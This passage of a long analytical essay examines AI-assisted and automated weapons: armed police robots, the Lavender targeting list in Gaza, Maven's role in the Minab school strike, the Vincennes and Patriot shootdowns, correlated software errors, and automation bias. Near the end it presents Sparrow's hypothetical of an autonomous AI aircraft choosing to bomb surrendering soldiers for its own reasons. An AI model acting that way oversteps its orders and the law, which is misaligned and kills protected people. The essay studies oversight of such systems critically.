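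Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and pepper spray, complicate the disagreement. A robot with a Taser will probably save lives if police send it in instead of officers with guns, but it will increase the use of force if they send it in when they would otherwise have kept talking. Both will presumably happen, and nobody has good figures on which would happen more often. The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal robots while a task force studies them, partly because the law already protects police from much of the liability for wrongdoing.

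### Rules for armed police robots and drones

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let the police kill with remote-controlled robots, as Har and Lauer reported in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022). The policy required an imminent risk of death to members of the public or officers. That condition could have allowed the use of the robot in Dallas, but not against the man alone in the house. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had objected that police gradually start to use equipment meant for extreme cases in everyday work. A week later, after a public outcry, the supervisors reversed their vote, and San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using robots to kill. Since the policy was already fairly strict, many opponents probably doubted that the police would keep to it.

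Few places have followed. A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission, but it does not cover robots on the ground. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 and deliberately left room for less-lethal ones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) therefore exaggerates slightly when it says that Americans have no laws to protect them from armed police drones and robots.

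Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would do more, though most have large exceptions. One in New York State would stop civilians, but not police, from arming robots, while one in Montana would stop both, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A Massachusetts bill would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, but Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* reports that police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat. The Massachusetts bill would also let people sue anyone who harms them by violating it.

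New York City's police already have a policy against arming their robots. City council member Jennifer Gutierrez wants to make the ban permanent and extend it to any use of a robot that is likely to injure someone, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Her bill would not apply to drones, which is a serious omission because companies are now putting more effort into them.

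A bill in Congress would set up a federal trial of "non-lethal" police drones for dangerous calls. The National Police Association (2026), which supports the bill, gives cameras and sensors as examples of what the drones would carry. Police already fly drones with cameras, so the trial's value and danger would depend on what else counts as non-lethal.

Manufacturers' limits on arming their robots may not last. In June 2026 EFF reported that Adam Bry, who runs the large drone maker Skydio, had called it "misguided" for a company like his to forbid customers to arm its drones. Bry was answering a question about the military, so EFF's conclusion that Skydio would put no limits on the police goes beyond what he said. Another company, Axon, paused work on a Taser drone for school shootings after a public backlash. But a newer firm, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools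 for autumn 2026, with drones that crash into an attacker or spray him with an irritant.

Force by a robot is easiest to justify in a school shooting, because the gunman is trying to kill people who cannot defend themselves. The doubts about these drones are mostly practical. EFF says the company's demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins under controlled conditions. It also points out that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit the children running away behind it.

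## Lavender: a machine that names targets for humans to approve

In Ukraine and Dallas, a person picked the target and a robot carried the weapon. Lavender, a computer system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, reversed those roles. It picked out people to kill, officers approved the names, and pilots dropped the bombs.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’*, an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published on 3 April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers supplied data on known militants, and the software looked for other people with similar habits, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a militant. One officer said the developers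 had also counted some civil defence workers as militants. Software trained on such examples will tend to give high scores to people whose habits resemble those of rescue workers.

Somebody has to choose the score above which a person becomes a target, and a lower cut-off means a longer list. At its longest, the list held about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged that about 90 percent of them had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one source says officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man. The armed groups have no women fighters, so this check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man listed by mistake.

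Abraham explained to Democracy Now! that a second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list so that the army could bomb them at home at night. An error in the list could therefore lead the army to kill a whole family.

### What Israel denies and what nobody has verified

Israel's military, the IDF, replied that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the likely civilian harm.

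Part of this is compatible with what the officers said. Abraham's sources described actual practice, which can differ from what a directive tells analysts to do. Officers can also treat a database as a list of targets even if nobody designed it as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the denial that any AI system identifies militants contradicts the officers' account of the scores.

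RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems. Fortune (2024) repeated the officers' claims without verifying them. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The 20-second figure is especially doubtful because it comes from one source. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the main fault lay with the people who set the standard, not with hurried officers. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how its staff decided that a name in their sample was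 correct.

### What the figures would imply

This illustration assumes that the reported figures are right and that officers reviewed the whole list. An error rate of 10 percent would put 3,700 wrong names on it. At 20 seconds a name, the review would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days would finish in less than three days. At half an hour a name, it would take 18,500 hours, and the same ten officers would need most of a year.

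The 3,700 is an estimate of wrong names, not wrongful deaths. The army may have attacked only some of the people on the list, and many of those who died in such strikes would have been relatives and neighbours who were not on it. The true number of wrong names could also be higher. According to +972, the staff checked whether people had links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. A ministry clerk has such a link but is normally a civilian.

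### Who is the holder?

The choice of a particular person as a target happens before the pilot aims and fires. A commander sets the cut-off, the software applies it to individuals, and an officer approves or refuses each name. The pilot gets a set of coordinates and usually doesn't know who lives there, which was true long before AI. If the weapon's holder is whoever aims and fires, the holder is still the pilot, but that definition leaves out how the target was chosen.

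That officer shares in the choice if he would have refused some names after looking at the evidence. If he would have approved every man on the list, the same people would die without him. Lavender would then work much like the sentry gun left alone on the road, even though people could truthfully say it had a human in the loop.

The supervisor of an automatic sentry gun may have only seconds to step in, but an officer reviewing Lavender's names can usually take longer, because someone who sleeps at home every night will usually still be there tomorrow. If officers really spent 20 seconds on each name, the technology did not require them to decide that quickly.

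### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted it. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more such errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

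The largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

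The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who trusted AI more than average paid attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, while the others largely ignored this.

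Switching to the advice does not necessarily show automation bias, though, because the advice was often right. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, against 50 percent expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. The evidence for the fall at the top of the scale comes from few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

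Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of the 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. If one counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences between the groups, the rates are about 8 and 18 percent. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they were also better at the task and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

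The same experiment may overstate how often cadets rejected correct advice. It puts the rate at about 45 percent of trials in both groups, which would make distrust the bigger problem, but that figure probably includes rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 percent of them, so there should be about 519 trials with advice in all. The paper counts 516, which suggests that it left out few or none of the matching rounds. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept his answer may then be counted as having rejected the advice.

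Neither experiment is much like Lavender. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas the officers Abraham interviewed say they approved names without seeing the evidence. Even a well-trained sceptic could do little in that position. If the army told its officers to adopt the list, they were following a policy, which is different from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction, and would blame senior commanders for such a policy.

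### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read the evidence for and against approving a name. The time needed varies by case, but nobody can assess months of phone records in 20 seconds.

He also needs information from a source the software did not use. If the software took a wrong address from a database, he will get the same wrong address when he looks it up there. A recent photograph or a phone call to someone who knows the area might reveal the mistake.

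The person approving a target must be able to refuse without harming his career, and a refusal has to stop the attack until somebody answers his objection. Abraham's sources say their superiors kept pressing them for more targets. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source said it was not feasible for people to review every target AI produces. If that is true, it is a reason to produce fewer targets, because an army should not escape its legal duty to verify targets by making lists too long to check.

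Finally, somebody has to record the refusals and compare them with the error rate. Suppose that one name in ten is wrong and reviewers refuse one in 200. Even if every refusal is correct, they still approve 95 percent of the wrong names. A high refusal rate proves little by itself, because reviewers may be rejecting correct names. A better test would be to slip in names the army knows to be false, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

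### How well people choose targets by themselves

According to +972, the Israeli army used to reserve this kind of attack on a man in his home for senior commanders. An officer had to review the evidence against each man and confirm where he lived, which took a long time and kept the lists short.

No army publishes how often such a process picks the wrong person. The closest available figures are for recognizing objects. According to Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Air Force Times, human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven, the main American AI targeting system, was correct about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Recognizing a truck in a picture is a different task from deciding whether a man is a fighter, so the analysts' 16 percent error rate does not show that Lavender, with an error rate of 10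 percent, was better than people.

People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American intelligence officers had placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that address. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone crew watched an aid worker's car for hours, mistook his water containers for explosives and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew had much more than 20 seconds, but they interpreted what they saw in light of their first suspicion.

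The larger difference is volume. If officers chose 100 people by hand and got 16 wrong, their error rate would be worse than Lavender's, but they would list 16 innocent people rather than 3,700. Software also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty American soldiers with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

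### AI targeting in the war with Iran

According to Airwars, American officers first said publicly in February 2024 that machine learning had helped find targets for particular strikes, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The United States used such tools on a far larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

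The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's role at a conference in March, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans made the final decisions on what to strike and when. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) goes further than these official accounts, reporting that Maven also ranked targets and drafted legal justifications with the help of Claude, an AI model whose maker, Anthropic, was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

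On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall had separated the school from the compound since at least 2016, and the school had its own website.

The Pentagon has published no findings. In March, an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026). Four months after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Congress was considering a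 law to force its release.

In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. The finding is not binding and is weaker than a criminal conviction. The White House dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

Everything else about the cause comes from leaks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon inquiry blamed old intelligence, dated images and too much reliance on AI. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but his note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff reportedly expected Maven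 to flag outdated information. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

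Earlier leaks suggested that AI was not to blame. Officials told The New York Times that it was an "unlikely" cause, according to Gizmodo, and Semafor reported its sources' view under the headline *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's. Nothing published so far shows that software chose the school by itself or mistook it for a barracks. The mistake was in the military's records, and people may have relied on software to catch it. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors.

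A slower team without Maven might have made the same mistake, as the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade suggests. But it would have had more time to find the school's website or look at a recent photograph. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, nobody outside it can say how much the software, the haste and the staff cuts were each to blame.

Palantir has since added tools that search for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and they have reportedly found some. These tools are useful, as long as reviewers do not also treat a target as cleared when the tools find no inconsistencies. Using another AI model as the second reviewer may not help much. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, tested models from eight developers, and that many of them regularly marked the Minab school as a military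 target. The satellite photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed the dividing wall. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school as a target in 69 percent of trials in which Vals said the images were real, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic replied that such uses break its rules and that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The tests were much simpler than real targeting and do not show what caused the strike. But they suggest that several models could make the same mistake about the same photograph, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a target is military.

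## Two air-defence errors: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Unlike an officer reviewing Lavender's names, an air-defence crew often cannot take longer to decide, because whatever is on the radar may reach them in minutes. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an airliner for a fighter, even though the ship's computers showed its altitude correctly. In 2003 the software of the Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, mistook a British jet for a missile, and the crew trusted the software. Both cases bear on the second claimed difference, error, and especially on whether people and machines make the same kinds of mistake.

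### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that uses a powerful radar and computers to track many ships and aircraft at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

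Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He and his team were American officers judging their own side, and they were generous to the captain. They also accepted that the ship was in international waters, which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when the plane was shot down, admitted in 1992 was wrong. But they acknowledged that the crew's memories did not match the tapes on the most important points.

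The crew had reasons to expect an attack. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and the air force shared, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable on the ship. An operator labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy", as his standing orders required.

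Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers a challenge with a code. The airliner's transponder sent the same civilian-type code throughout the flight. But one operator briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. He had selected the airliner on his screen but had not moved the zone from which his equipment received replies, so the zone stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there, and the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far. A second operator challenged the airliner again and got only the civilian-type code, but this did not rule out a military aircraft, because they can send such codes too. About three minutes after take-off, somebody tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

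Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his two guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to listen to the distress frequency. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

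At about 15 miles the second operator, who had by now decided it was an F-14, began calling out that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing through 11,000 feet, as his own console showed. The large screens could not display height. The air-warfare officer next to Rogers also had the correct figure on his console but passed on the report without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. Rogers turned the firing key with the aircraft about 10 miles away and still climbing.

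A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the false report to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what he already believes. Fogarty also thought that the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The equipment may also have contributed. Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the number to 4131. Two minutes before the missiles hit, when track 4474 was a different aircraft 110 miles away, one operator called it up for five seconds. Anyone who called up 4474 expecting the airliner would have read out the other aircraft's altitude.

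After the shooting, the crew reported that their target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The airliner did not descend through that height until 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor.

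The senior officers who read the report disagreed about whether the errors had mattered. Fogarty believed that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's data, he might not have fired. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked, and the crew could not have proved in time that it was harmless. But his argument would apply to almost any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during a battle, flew towards an American ship and missed its radio calls.

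Another crew, on the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the same aircraft correctly. Two of them took Flight 655 for a pilgrims' flight. Their captain noted that it was at 11,000 feet, had no radar switched on and would not pass close to his ship. He also knew that F-14s were poor at attacking ships, and he turned his attention elsewhere. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading towards the Sides.

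### A symbol on the Patriot's screen

A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, which keeps a person in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is only on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He says the Army never fully grasped how much harder it is to tell targets apart in the lower sky, where friendly aircraft fly. The software's rules proved "brittle" there, meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

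During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews were there to stop ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. Its transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that did not show in the cockpit. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's reconstruction of what happened next.

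The Patriot's software classifies an object partly by its flight path and partly by whether it answers a challenge. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types worldwide, not on the few that Iraq might have had. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They challenged it and got no reply. The aircraft might have answered a simpler type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had about one minute to decide. (According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction.)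 They fired at the Tornado and killed both airmen.

Waiting would have been the right decision, because the board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The error would have been much easier to prevent in the preceding weeks, by narrowing the criteria, loading the codes or routing returning aircraft away from the batteries. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

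Commanders then wanted a second check before any shot. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the officer's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the target's expected position, the missile switched on its own radar seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

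Anyone who had remembered the automatic mode could have stopped the launch. An operator could also have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board said there was enough evidence to justify aborting it and recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a separate military investigation traced the error to operators at two batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold them responsible.

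### Whether the machine or the person should have decided

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait relied on software that was wrong and had little other information. It isn't safe to conclude from these errors that the computer should have decided whether to fire on the Vincennes, or that the crew should have decided in Kuwait.

Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly but could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed it could. If the Navy had set it to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings, it would have shot down Flight 655 even if nobody had panicked. The correct height would have saved the passengers only if somebody had written a rule that treated a steady climb as a sign of peaceful intent. Stress and expectation would not have affected the machine,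 but its rules would still have come from people who had to imagine the situation in advance.

The Army also needed automation in Iraq, because people working by hand would often be too slow to engage ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. At least eight of these shots succeeded, and none of the missiles did any damage.

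Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a low error rate per sortie meant that a large share of the Patriots' engagements were mistakes. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so about 18 percent of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects on the screen would be hostile. With so many allied jets flying, the same software needed to be far more accurate for its hostile identifications to be equally trustworthy.

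People also mistake friendly machines for enemy ones. In a third incident in Iraq, an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery he took for an enemy one, though nobody was hurt. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many causes, including the strain of such deployments on the crews watching the screens.

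### Supervising a machine in one minute

Armies often answer worries about automatic weapons by promising that a person will supervise them. For the Patriot crew, supervision meant noticing the missile symbol, doubting it, finding evidence against it and deciding to hold fire, all within about a minute. The screen was not much help because it shows the computer's conclusions as icons, as MIT Technology Review explains. A missile icon shows how the software classified an object, but not how uncertain that classification was. To judge that, a supervisor needs information from outside the machine, and this crew's link to the wider air picture was very poor.

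Boredom makes the task harder. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and worse at taking over a complicated process they have not been following closely. A crew that fires manually keeps track of the air battle because it has to, but a supervising crew may first have to work out what is happening, which leaves it too little time to judge whether the machine is wrong.

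More automation therefore requires better training, since the supervisor must know how the software works and where it tends to fail. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Army instead cut its crews' training and let their experience decline. Instructors concentrated on ballistic missiles, and the Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air "have atrophied". The crews' trust in the Patriot was not simply automation bias, because the Army had taught them to trust it.

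Hawley had warned of most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He concludes that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, however the manual describes it. For about 20 years, he adds, American air-defence systems have had to remain under "positive human control", but officials treat "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough. He is not sure that any amount of training would make people reliable supervisors of such a system, but he does not think current machines are reliable enough to operate without them.

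One option is to decide more before the fighting starts. An army can reserve automatic mode for places where no friendly aircraft fly, or set up safe corridors for returning jets. It can also require permission from a higher headquarters. The US Air Force did this after White's death, barring Patriots from firing without its approval even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes but, in Hawley's view, took the Patriots out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended.

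### A thousand guns with the same software

Three other members of the Vincennes's crew also believed that the airliner was descending. Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently, and several of them were listening to the same voice circuits. If all four got the idea from one man's shouting, their agreement added no evidence to his report. That would be a correlated error, in which many holders of a weapon make the same mistake at once because of a shared cause. Identical software is an especially strong shared cause.

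Suppose an army has N guns, and each must decide once whether to fire. Each gun errs with probability p. The correlation r measures how far two guns tend to err together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always do the same thing. The expected number of errors is Np, whatever r is. To find how widely the number varies, count each error as 1 and each correct decision as 0. Every gun then has a variance of p(1 − p). Every ordered pair of guns adds a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. Adding these up gives:

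Variance of the number of errors = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 1,000 guns, each with an error probability of 0.001, the army should expect one error on average. If the guns err independently, the standard deviation is about 1, the chance of no errors is 37 percent, and the chance of six or more is less than one in a thousand.

If r is 0.1, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to 100.9, and the standard deviation becomes about 10. Since the average is only one error, this means that usually almost nothing goes wrong, but occasionally a great deal does. Suppose, for example, that each gun has a 32 percent chance of relying on a shared database for its decision and otherwise errs independently. The database is wrong one time in a thousand, and then about 320 guns err together. The rest of the time, fewer than one gun errs on average. Other arrangements could produce the same correlation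 with a different pattern of disasters.

With perfect correlation, there are 999 chances in 1,000 that no gun errs and one chance in 1,000 that all of them do.

These armies have the same number of victims on average, but a thousand wrongful shots in the same minute could wipe out a column of refugees or start a war before anyone could react. When errors happen separately, commanders can switch off the other guns after the first one, much as they changed the Patriots' procedures within days of the Tornado's loss.

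Guns with identical software err together only when they meet the same situation. The American batteries in 2003 presumably all had the same broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but only one shot down a Tornado. The others did not have a jet without a working transponder descending towards them. The risk of simultaneous errors is greatest when many guns face the same problem at once, such as jamming, unusual weather or an enemy trick that works on all of them.

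A separate danger is that even small risks add up over many observations. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If each of two million observations carried a one-in-a-million risk of a shootdown, there would be two shootdowns on average, even if every error was independent.

Human soldiers don't judge independently either, because they share orders, maps and training, and every Patriot crew had learned to trust the same system. But people in the same army vary more than copies of a program do. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides served in the same navy, faced the same threat warnings and followed the same aircraft at the same time, but only the Vincennes's captain thought it was hostile.

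The best argument for identical software is that one repair also fixes every copy. If programmers narrow the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, every battery that installs the update stops making that mistake. An army has to retrain people one by one, and according to Hawley, it usually moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become really proficient. This difference gives machines a considerable advantage if their errors are rare, separate and easy to diagnose.

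The Patriot's history suggests that the hard part of preventing such errors is diagnosing them. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado's crew, but not White, because the events that led to his death began with a false report of a ballistic missile. The standby rule, meant to prevent another accident, created a new way for one to happen. The Army later added more oversight and taught crews to question the system, yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. An update can also spread a new fault to every copy. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

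An army could reduce the correlation by buying guns with software from different companies. Recent research on language models suggests that this may help less than hoped. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If the questions had four options and the wrong ones were equally tempting, chance alone would produce about 33 percent. Models from the same company were more alike, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. The Vals tests with photographs of the Minab school suggest the same.

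The r in the formula depends on how often two models err on the same question, not on whether they choose the same wrong answer, so the 60 percent is not a value for r. Test questions also differ from radar tracks. Still, the finding gives an army reason to measure how often its suppliers' systems fail together before counting them as independent checks on each other.

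## Sparrow's robot war crime: who is to blame when no human chose the target

After the air-defence errors of 1988 and 2003, investigators could trace the mistakes to people, such as the officer who passed on a false report without checking his console, or the programmers who drew the Patriot's criteria too broadly. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a killing for which Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be held responsible. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine's sensors and orders are not at fault. In his example, it attacks in full knowledge of the situation and for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who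 did the same would face trial for a war crime.

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if, as a rule, somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A fully autonomous weapon chooses its targets for reasons that it has partly formed by itself, so neither its programming nor its orders settle what it will do.
3. Its programmers cannot fairly answer for those choices.
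4. The commander who sends it cannot fairly answer for them either.
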